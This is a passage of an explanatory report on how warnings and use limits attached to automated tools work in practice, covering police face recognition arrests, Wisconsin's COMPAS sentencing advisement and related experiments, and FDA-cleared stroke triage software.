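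| Source of force | When it applies | Main weakness in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Printed caveat (Williams) | When the lead arrives | Does not define adequate further evidence |
| Written policy (Woodruff, Gatlin, Osorio) | Throughout the investigation | Supervisors may not enforce it, and a poor lineup can satisfy it |
| Court-supervised settlement (Detroit since 2024) | Before a lineup, and again before an arrest | Covers one city and expires in 2028 |
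| Personal liability (Woodruff, Osorio) | Months or years after the arrest | A lineup pick may defeat the claim |

The settlement looks the strongest of the four because it applies before anyone goes to jail and specifically excludes the combination of evidence that failed in Detroit. But obtaining it took a wrongful arrest and three years of litigation. Personal liability applies in more places, but its effect on individual officers may be modest, since the city agreed to pay Williams.

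### What police records show

The Washington Post's survey is the broadest evidence that these departments are not unusual. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 lacked the detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Those 15 were in 12 states, and in most cases the arrests contradicted the department's own policy.

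The 15 departments are 65 percent of those with usable records but only 20 percent of all 75. If every department with missing or vague records had also made an uncorroborated arrest, the total would be 67, or 89 percent, so the true share of the 75 could be anywhere from 20 to 89 percent. The survey also counts departments rather than arrests, so it doesn't distinguish a department that checks nearly every lead from one that checks none. An uncorroborated arrest is not necessarily mistaken; one of the four people arrested in Florence pleaded guilty to theft.

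The wording of the reports suggests why later readers did not object. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In another report, police wrote that they had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. Many complaints, including the one against Gatlin, stated only that the suspect "has been identified". A department can keep the lead-only rule in its manual while its officers omit it from the documents that prosecutors and judges read.

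Some of this may be automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. In a 2012 study the Post cites, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with prints a computer had placed at the top of its list. If face searches have the same effect, officers may believe they have confirmed a match themselves, so a warning against relying on the software alone will not seem to apply to them.

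### Whether the fault lies with users

Police credit face recognition with solving many difficult cases. Investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, alongside phone location data and social media posts, and more than 1,200 convictions followed. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, argues that the technology works and officers misuse it. Companies can also cite their contracts in their defense. Before police in Louisiana wrongly arrested Randal Quran Reid, an agency there had agreed in writing to verify any identity that Clearview AI's software suggested.

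The case of Jason Vernau supports this view. Miami police arrested him in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the footage, so better software would not have helped him. But the bank had sent the police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque. Checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake.

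Still, nobody knows how much of the fault lies with users overall. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that no one has independently tested the software as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. More importantly, a use limit is meant to govern users, so if officers often ignore it, blaming them means admitting that the label is too weak.

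### The missing denominator

Known wrongful arrests in the United States rose from eight in the Post's January 2025 count to at least 15 by June 2026, according to Common Dreams. The increase may reflect better reporting as much as more mistakes. For instance, police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the ACLU's letters about her case date from 2026.

These cases usually come to light through a lawsuit or a persistent defence lawyer. The defendant needs evidence of innocence and has to find out that there was a face search. Gatlin's public defender had never heard of police using the technology until she saw it in his police report. At the time of the Post's survey, only seven states had a law explicitly requiring disclosure. People who plead guilty or cannot prove where they were may never appear in the count. When a detective checks a lead and drops it, there is no arrest and may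 be no public record that the warning worked.

The failure rate cannot be calculated because the number of leads police followed up is unknown. To take two hypothetical totals, fifteen wrongful arrests would be one in 100 if police had followed up 1,500 leads, and one in 10,000 if they had followed up 150,000. *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations over four years, supplied by departments in 15 states. Clearview AI alone has told potential investors that 3,100 US departments use its software. The missing total also weakens the police's case, because a list of solved crimes leaves out the searches that led nowhere or to the wrong person.

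Detroit may come closest to filling this gap. Its police must report the number of searches and leads to a civilian board every week. The settlement also required an audit of every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, with a written record of the independent evidence in each case. That record would show how often detectives made an arrest or sought a warrant without independent evidence. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit is complete.

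More failures may surface in New Jersey, where the state Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal case, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The ruling applies only to cases that are prosecuted, so it will not show how many leads officers checked and discarded.

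## Risk-score warnings in Wisconsin sentencing, and an experiment that tested them

In 2013 a judge in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, received a report that rated Eric Loomis as high risk and warned that risk scores were not meant to decide whether an offender goes to prison. The judge cited the score when he ruled out probation. Unlike the judge who signed the warrant for Robert Dillon, he had the warning in its original words. Three years later the state's supreme court upheld the sentence and ordered a longer warning for future cases. Two researchers then tested the longer warning on people with jury experience.

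### What a COMPAS score measures

The score came from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed it to help corrections staff place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a COMPAS report has two parts. A needs assessment covers problems with work, housing or drugs. A risk assessment uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

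A high score means that people with similar records reoffend more often, but it can't show which of them will. Wisconsin's corrections department warns its staff that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision before will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offences.

Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a simple weighted sum. The review also reports how well six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, rank people by risk. If you pick at random one person who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, the tools give the first person the higher score between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin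 toss.

The score reaches a judge inside a presentence report. After a guilty plea, the judge may order an investigation of the offender's background, and a corrections officer writes up the findings and attaches the COMPAS results. The judge and the defendant get the same report. This decision chain is much shorter than those in the police cases, but it has an extra step at the end, when the prosecutor orally describes to the judge what the report shows.

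### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The other counts were "read in", so the judge could consider them at sentencing.

Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The officer explained in the report that COMPAS was for finding offenders who would benefit from treatment and for choosing what to work on during supervision. The officer added that it was "very important to remember" that scores "are not intended to determine" whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

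The prosecutor left this out when he told the court that the report showed a high risk of violence and of reoffending, and that these were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge, Scott Horne, then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his history on supervision) and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

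Ruling out probation meant choosing prison, so Horne had used the score for a decision that the label excluded. It's less clear that the score made any difference. Loomis had left prison two months before his arrest, and police had arrested or charged him four times while he was on probation, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition*, filed when Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The state's lawyers stress that Horne went through this history at length before he mentioned COMPAS. When Loomis challenged the sentence, Horne said that the score had only corroborated his own view and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it.

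Horne may well have been right about the sentence, but "corroborated" overstates what the score added. COMPAS risk scores rest largely on criminal history. The questions in Loomis's report included how many times police had arrested him (twelve) and how often he had gone back into custody while on parole (five or more). Horne had already weighed that record, so a score computed mostly from it added little independent support.

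### What the court allowed and what it forbade

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check the secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and COMPAS took his sex into account. The justices rejected all three arguments. They said Loomis could check the answers that staff had entered into the software and argue that the result was wrong. They also said that a judge who weighs other factors along with the score is still sentencing an individual. Taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on sex in sentencing him.

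The court did set conditions. Judges may use a COMPAS score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative;
- assessing whether someone can be supervised safely and effectively in the community;
- setting the terms of probation and supervision, and responding to violations.

Judges may not use a risk score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

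Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits. The court also wanted the written advisement to give judges five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
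- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Four of the five cautions concern accuracy, and the last concerns purpose. Better evidence could remove the first four, and the court said that officials should update the list as research comes in. The caution about purpose would remain, because a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. The court pointed out that a person's risk of future crime has no bearing on how much punishment they deserve.

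The permitted and forbidden uses overlap, however. If a judge decides that someone can't be supervised safely in the community, that person will usually go to prison. The court dealt with this through the word "determinative": the score may count towards the decision but may not settle it. In effect, it turned a limit on purpose into a limit on weight. The corrections department's wording allows either reading, since "determine" can mean to settle a question or to help decide it. A guideline from the National Center for State Courts, which the justices quoted with approval, is stricter. Under it, a score should not be an "aggravating or mitigating factor" in the severity of a sentence at all, however small its contribution. (The European Union's highest court has since held that a score can itself be the decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.)

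Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but was concerned about the wording. She thought a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with everything else, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it, and she complained that the majority had used the two words interchangeably. Her distinction is clear enough when the other evidence all points one way, but less so when that evidence leaves a judge evenly divided between probation and prison and a high score tips the decision. The judge has then weighed the score as one factor among many, but the prison sentence also depended on it.

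The court could avoid that problem because Horne had said that the score changed nothing. A defendant who thinks the score did affect the sentence must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and the best evidence is usually what the judge said aloud. If the judge read the score but never mentioned it, the defendant has almost no evidence for an appeal. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show whether they had taken in the warning. She also thought the court had understood COMPAS poorly. Lawyers for both sides could answer few of the justices' questions about how it worked, and the majority had refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The US Supreme Court declined the case in 2017.

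### Paul Zilly's extra six months

*Machine Bias* (Angwin et al., 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes another Wisconsin case, in which the judge said the score had changed the sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. But COMPAS rated Zilly high risk for violent crime and medium risk for general reoffending. Judge James Babler called the risk assessment "about as bad as it could be", overturned the deal, and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

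At a later hearing in November 2013, Zilly's public defender called Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. He had gradually become more open to its use in court, but he disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. Babler then cut the prison term by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that term if he had never had the score.

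Horne and Babler each explained afterward how they would have decided without a risk score they had already seen. Babler's account is more convincing because he had to admit that the first sentence he imposed was too long, while Horne's account protected the sentence he had imposed. Both accounts may still be inexact. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges who use a different risk tool, cites earlier experiments in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them. This is a problem for a rule that depends on judges knowing when a score has swayed them.

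Zilly was sentenced before the supreme court issued its advisement, so his case can't count as a failure of the advisement's five cautions. Babler changed his mind because the tool's creator testified live about Zilly's sentence, and few defendants will ever have such testimony.

### The dispute over the advisement

The court allowed the scores mainly because judges would otherwise be guessing. Officials often decide what treatment to require or how long supervision should last by intuition or habit rather than tested evidence. A low score can also help a defendant. The American Bar Association has warned that low-risk people may become more likely to reoffend if they are imprisoned alongside high-risk ones. The justices trusted judges to spot inaccurate scores. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with an assessment in about 10 percent of cases, and the court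 expected judges to use similar discretion.

*State v. Loomis*, a comment on the ruling in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that the advisement will not work. One objection is that a judge who has read only the advisement can't tell how much to discount a score, such as whether to treat an eight as a seven or ignore it. Judges learn that some studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but not which studies or how serious the questions are. ProPublica had found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool marked black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe disputes that analysis.

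The comment also argues that judges lack the information to evaluate the tool for themselves and are under pressure to use it. Some states require risk assessments at sentencing, and professional bodies recommend them. Another problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even if it is a poor guide. A judge might add months to a sentence without noticing the score's influence.

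Others had similar doubts. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), called the court's faith in the secret method "unwarranted" because people tend to rely on automated decisions. A ProPublica report, published by Urban Milwaukee as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, suggested that judges might find the instructions hard to follow in practice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that if COMPAS is too risky to use without a judge's oversight, there is "scant evidence" that oversight makes it safe.

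The objection about missing information seems the hardest to answer, because it applies even to a careful judge with no bias towards numbers. The objections about anchoring and over-reliance are claims about how judges behave, which Wisconsin could in principle have checked against its own sentences. But the court ordered no audit, whereas the Detroit settlement required police to review years of past arrests. Presentence reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't easily see whether a given report carried the advisement or whether anyone had updated it. There is therefore little public evidence of how Wisconsin judges use the advisement today, and the best test of its wording comes from an experiment.

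### The warning in an experiment

For *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) recruited 878 Americans who had jury experience and were not lawyers or judges. Participants considered fifty past cases in which it was known whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. They saw a machine prediction, estimated the likelihood of reoffending, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail. Some also saw the warnings that the Wisconsin court requires.

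The warnings changed the estimates and the participants' confidence but not the bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying the defendants who had gone on to reoffend. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises the other versions the researchers then tried.

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put the warnings in easily accessible language | Essentially the same result |
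| Also told participants how inaccurate the predictions were | Essentially the same result |
| Showed the prediction before participants had made any decision of their own | Warnings still did not affect bail decisions |
| Included more cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | No change |
| Told participants the true outcomes and rewarded correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
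| Added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and rewards | Participants followed the advice significantly less, but more so when it was closer to the truth |

The third version removed the first decision, because people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it whatever they read next, which could hide the effect of a warning. This change made no difference.

A warning can lower someone's estimate of risk without changing their yes-or-no decision, which changes only if the estimate crosses a cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone refuses bail whenever they think the chance of reoffending is above 50 percent. If a warning lowers their estimate from 70 percent to 62, they still refuse bail. A prison term can vary by months, so the same shift might have more effect on its length. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it chose the length of a sentence.

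Another possible explanation is that the machine's advice had little influence to begin with, so a warning couldn't reduce it much. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, ran a forerunner of this experiment with fifty cases from Broward County. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, saw a program's prediction along with a note that the program was right 68 percent of the time, and then answered again. The advice changed their answers only slightly, mostly towards predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. Participants did not follow the program more when they were told after each case whether it had been right, or when they were paid for accuracy, but they did when they were paid to follow it.

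The last row of the table is harder to explain that way, because reliance did fall there, though in the wrong cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program is right about 70 defendants in 100, and so is a reader who always follows it. A warning persuades the reader to reject the advice ten times. If all ten were the program's mistakes, the reader is now right about 80. If the ten were a random selection, about seven of them were good advice, and the total drops to about 66. Participants who saw the graphical warnings did worse than if they had rejected advice at random, because they were more likely to reject the better advice.

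A general caution makes this problem more likely because it applies equally to every score. It gives the reader a reason for doubt but no help in identifying which scores to doubt. The Wisconsin caution about minority offenders comes closest to singling out particular cases, but it does not indicate how much to correct a score. Information about a specific defendant, such as a mistaken answer in the COMPAS questionnaire, would be more useful.

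However, whether less reliance is a failure depends on the kind of limit. For the four cautions about accuracy, it is a failure if people discard good advice and keep bad advice. The rule that a score must not affect severity applies however accurate the score is, so a judge who ignored an excellent prediction when choosing the length of a sentence would be following it. The experiment measured how well people predicted reoffending, which fairly tests the cautions but not the rule about severity.

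The participants were also not judges, who have training and experience and must give reasons that a higher court may read. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay people in this type of study because real judges come from courts with different habits, and some already use such tools, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the advice. The method works well for finding out whether a warning can have an effect, but less well for estimating the size of that effect in a courtroom. Everyone in the warning groups read the warning directly, and no prosecutor then presented the score to them without it, as one did in Loomis's case. A judge also sees the same five cautions in one report after another, which probably makes them easier to skip.

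### Telling jurors and judges to disregard evidence

Courts have long used a similar remedy with jurors. When a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, the judge tells the jury to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) pooled 48 studies of this practice, with 8,474 participants. The inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not eliminate this effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

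That last finding slightly favours the Wisconsin advisement, which gives reasons. Another finding counts against it, because jurors gave extra weight to evidence that lawyers had contested and the judge then let in. The advisement similarly draws attention to a score and then lets the judge consider it, although a written notice may not work the same way as an argument in front of a jury.

Jurors also have a simpler task, because they are supposed to give the excluded evidence no weight at all. A Wisconsin judge may give the score some weight in deciding whether supervision is safe, but none in deciding how severe the sentence should be, and usually decides both at one hearing.

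Judges, like jurors, often struggle to disregard information they are not supposed to use. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested judges on hypothetical cases. The judges were influenced by information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing, and by a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege, even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. But they did manage to ignore a confession that police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer. They were also able to set aside what a search had turned up when deciding whether police had had probable cause for it. Part of the reason may be that judges are familiar with the legal rules for those two situations, which are well established, as the limits on COMPAS were not in 2016.

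The wording of an instruction can also change decisions. *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* replicated an earlier finding that telling jurors to search for the truth led them to misunderstand the prosecution's burden of proof, and to convict even when they had a reasonable doubt. That instruction concerned how to reach a verdict, whereas most of the Wisconsin cautions describe defects in a tool and leave the judge to decide what to do about them.

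### What judges do with risk scores

Studies of real courts suggest that risk tools have influenced judges less than critics of *Loomis* feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. There is little evidence on when those overrides improve decisions. They also don't show that the warnings work, since judges may override a score because they trust their own judgment more or care about things it doesn't measure.

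A modest average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. Zilly's six months would barely change statewide figures. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. It found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also continued to treat young defendants leniently despite their high risk, apparently because they considered them less to blame. The scores therefore affected severity in Virginia, a use that Wisconsin's label rules out, and judges resisted them mainly where they conflicted with an older sentencing principle.

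Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation along with the prediction to cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The recommendations changed what judges did even where the prediction stayed the same, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* emphasises in its account of the research.

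According to Albright, a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release. A high COMPAS score creates the opposite incentive, because a judge who grants probation despite it will have to explain that decision if the offender harms someone, and the five cautions offer only a partial excuse. An official instruction not to count the score towards prison might protect the judge better than a list of the tool's weaknesses. This is an inference from bail decisions in another state, but it would fit the finding that feedback and warnings did little in the experiments while a payment for following the advice worked.

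The eight judges in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* already used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants awaiting trial. The researchers added explanations of how a defendant's score would have differed if some fact about the case had been different. Several judges were confused at first. Once they understood that the explanations were hypothetical, they largely ignored them, and additional training did not change their decisions. The sample was very small, and the researchers accept that their design may have caused some of the confusion. To the researchers' surprise, one judge said that they had been asked to defer to the score, although judges officially keep full discretion over pretrial release.

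## Stroke triage software and chatbots labelled not for diagnosis

In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allowed Viz.ai to sell software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist by phone. The label ruled out using the alerts for diagnosis. Four years later the FDA wrote to health care providers because some seemed not to know about this limit.

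In Wisconsin, judges are supposed to get the warning in the same report as the risk score. Stroke triage software sends a notification to a specialist's phone only if it finds something.

### From the scanner to the specialist's phone

The software looks for large vessel occlusions, which are blockages in the main arteries of the brain. Doctors can often pull out the clot with a device threaded through an artery, a procedure called thrombectomy, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. To find the blockage, hospital staff inject dye into the bloodstream and take a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels. Normally a radiologist reads the scan and then telephones the specialist.

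Viz.ai's first product, ContaCT, adds a faster route to the specialist. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes, the hospital's system automatically sends a copy of the scan to a server, where the software traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye has filled them. If the filled stretch is shorter than 60 millimetres, the software sends an alert to the specialist's phone with a link to a compressed copy of the images. The original scan stays in the radiologist's queue, and a radiologist reads it whatever the software found.

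Other products move flagged scans up that queue. In *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care*, Haq, Derhab and colleagues (2024) counted 29 stroke triage products that the FDA had authorised by September 2024. Many of these look for bleeding rather than blockages.

The federal regulation for this clearance category, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the software to notify a chosen list of clinicians that an urgent scan is ready for review. The software may not highlight a location in the image or remove any scan from the reading queue, and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases". These limits apply to the software's design, so they hold even if a doctor has never read the label.

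The design can't control how a doctor interprets an alert. The FDA listed use for diagnosis as one of ContaCT's known risks and relied on design testing and labelling to reduce it. Viz.ai had not studied doctors reading scans with the software, arguing that its only output was a notification. The FDA also reasoned that if the software missed a blockage, the patient would get standard care and face no extra risk, but this is true only if doctors work as though the software weren't there.

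It may also be untrue where the software reorders the queue. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), a study by FDA scientists, models a department in which radiologists read every flagged scan before any unflagged one. If the software misses a patient's blockage, that patient waits behind everyone it flagged. In an invented example, if three flagged scans move ahead and each takes ten minutes to read, that patient would wait an extra half hour. Patients with flagged blockages wait less, especially where radiologists are few and busy.

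### Where the label drops out

ContaCT's label states that its findings are "not for diagnostic use beyond notification". Before deciding on care, the specialist must view the full-quality images on a diagnostic screen, evaluate the patient and talk to the treating doctor. The FDA repeated the point about the images in its 2018 press release.

Phone alerts from triage software may omit the warning that results are not for diagnosis. The American College of Radiology (2023) warned that doctors could mistake triage results for diagnoses because there was "minimal to no warning" that they were for triage only. It was also concerned that fast alerts could bypass the radiologist. The college represents radiologists, and it gave no count of how often either problem occurred. It noted that the same manufacturer commonly makes both the software and the phone app. If the college is right, the restriction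 is lost between a company's manual and its own app, before any doctor passes the result on.

The software's speed makes the limit on diagnosis harder to follow. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied Viz.ai's software in four Houston hospitals, where many alerts arrived before the images were available on the clinical viewing system. A specialist who followed the label had to wait for those images after already seeing an apparent answer. Viz.ai's representatives had held two days of training at each hospital. The researchers say the sessions were meant to remind staff of the launch, show them how to install the app and log in, solve technical problems and send test scans. Their list does not include explaining the limit on diagnosis, though the trainers may have mentioned it.

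### The FDA's letter of April 2022

In the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, the agency wrote that, judging by how the software was being used in practice, some providers might not know what it was for. It warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis and to injury or death. The letter made five recommendations:

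- Treat the software as a way of flagging suspicious scans, never as a replacement for interpretation by an imaging physician.
- Recognise that it cannot rule out a blockage, and that an unflagged scan may still contain one.
- Recognise that it can improve workflow when used to put suspected cases first.
- Remember that it leaves every scan in the queue, so a physician still interprets the unflagged ones.
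- Find out which arteries the manufacturer designed and tested it for, since it may not cover all of them.

The FDA did not describe the information that prompted the letter, and gave no number of misuses, injuries or deaths. It may have had a few worrying reports or evidence of a widespread habit. The FDA also treated the problem as a lack of awareness. A reminder may help a doctor who has never seen the limit, but probably not one who knows it and has learned to trust the alerts anyway. The FDA said it was working with manufacturers to keep providers informed, but it announced no change to the alerts. In July 2023 it updated the letter with a new study of the software's performance and left the recommendations unchanged.

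### When no alert arrives

The warning about unflagged scans is the hardest to deliver because the software sends nothing when it doesn't flag a scan. Even if a company printed "for triage only" on every alert, a doctor who received no alert would never see it and could still assume the scan was clean. The FDA-published labelling of a later brain-scan product, Annalise Enterprise, states that results are not intended "to rule out specific findings". This is the right limit, but the doctor's phone doesn't display it when there is no alert.

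The study the FDA added to its letter, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst et al., 2023), shows how many blockages can go without a phone alert. It looked back at consecutive suspected strokes at two hospitals, each using a different FDA-cleared product, and compared the software's results with the original radiology reports. Sensitivity is the share of real blockages that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of scans without a blockage that it left unflagged.

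| | Hospital A (704 cases) | Hospital B (642 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sensitivity | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity in the internal carotid and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1) | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity with the next segments (M2) added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity in all the proximal segments studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Cases with no result from the software | 79 | 20 |

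In the largest arteries, the software performed roughly as its manufacturers claimed, although Hospital A's product fell somewhat short. Most of the drop in sensitivity comes from counting arteries the products may not cover. The manufacturer of Hospital A's product claimed to assess only the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries, and the manufacturer of Hospital B's did not specify which arteries it assessed. Doctors who don't know this will assume a missing alert covers more arteries than the manufacturer tested. The comparison would also count a blockage as absent if both the software and the radiologist missed it, so the true sensitivity could be even lower.

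Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scans contain a blockage somewhere in these arteries. At Hospital A, where the software's sensitivity is 59.9 percent, it would flag about 60 of those 100 scans and miss about 40. At Hospital B it would miss about 41. If all 100 blockages were in the internal carotid or M1, it would miss about 15 at Hospital A and 9 at Hospital B.

Doctors may not notice misses on this scale, because most unflagged scans have no blockage. Hospital A's specificity for the largest arteries was 91.9 percent. If the same figure holds for all the arteries, the software correctly does not flag 827 of the 900 scans without a blockage. Adding the 40 misses gives 867 unflagged scans. A doctor who treated all of them as clean would be right about 95 percent of the time but would overlook 40 percent of the blockages.

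*AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) found that Viz.ai's product detected every blockage at the top of the internal carotid and 93 percent of those in M1, but only 49 percent of those in M2. The paper still praised the software's high negative predictive value (the share of unflagged scans that are truly clean) as a protection against missing treatable patients. M2 blockages are often treatable too, and accounted for 51 of the 243 thrombectomy patients in the Houston study.

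Silence can also mean that the software produced no result, as happened with 11 percent of Hospital A's cases. Mair, White and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke*, tested a British product, e-CTA, on scans from 668 patients. The software failed to process scans from 18 percent of the patients, who were typically about ten years older than the rest. In the scans it did process, it missed 28 percent of the arterial abnormalities that experts had found. Many of the scans were old, which may have made them harder to process. Mair and colleagues still concluded that users need to be able to interpret the scans themselves.

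More recent evidence supports this. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, pooled 11 studies with almost 11,000 patients and found a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, though results varied widely between studies. The review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports false alerts in up to 20 to 30 percent of cases in routine use, which could lead doctors to ignore alerts that matter.

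These studies measure what the software missed. *CATalyze-AI*, a study of a network of hospitals that refer stroke patients to a central one, gives limited evidence of what doctors did next. Of 54 patients whose angiogram the software had rated as unlikely to show a blockage, 14 had a thrombectomy anyway. Their doctors evidently did not take a low rating as ruling out a blockage. But a low rating on a screen is easier to notice than a missing alert, and doctors in a study may be more careful than usual.

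### The case for the software

The main argument for these products is speed. In Viz.ai's submission to the FDA, specialists received an alert about 7 minutes after the scan on average, compared with 59 minutes for a call from the radiologist. This comparison covered only 44 patients, all of whom had blockages that the software caught.

The Houston study is stronger evidence because it was a randomised trial. The hospitals switched on the alerts one after another in random order, except that the academic hospital went last. Time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11 minutes. Deaths fell from 31 percent to 13 percent, but Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. They found no difference in disability after 90 days, though they considered the trial too small to detect one.

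Elsewhere the results are mixed. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, reported faster treatment at one centre after it adopted Viz.ai's product; one author works for the company. One hospital network cut transfer times by 37 minutes, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*. But *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* found quicker radiology reports and no change in time to treatment, and transfer decisions in *CATalyze-AI* were no faster than before.

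The Houston trial can't show whether doctors wrongly take the absence of an alert to mean there is no blockage, because it included only patients who had a thrombectomy. If the software missed a blockage and doctors sent the patient to a ward untreated, that patient would not appear in the results. The study by Akhter and colleagues selected its patients in the same way. Both studies could detect a real gain in speed for treated patients, but not harm to untreated ones.

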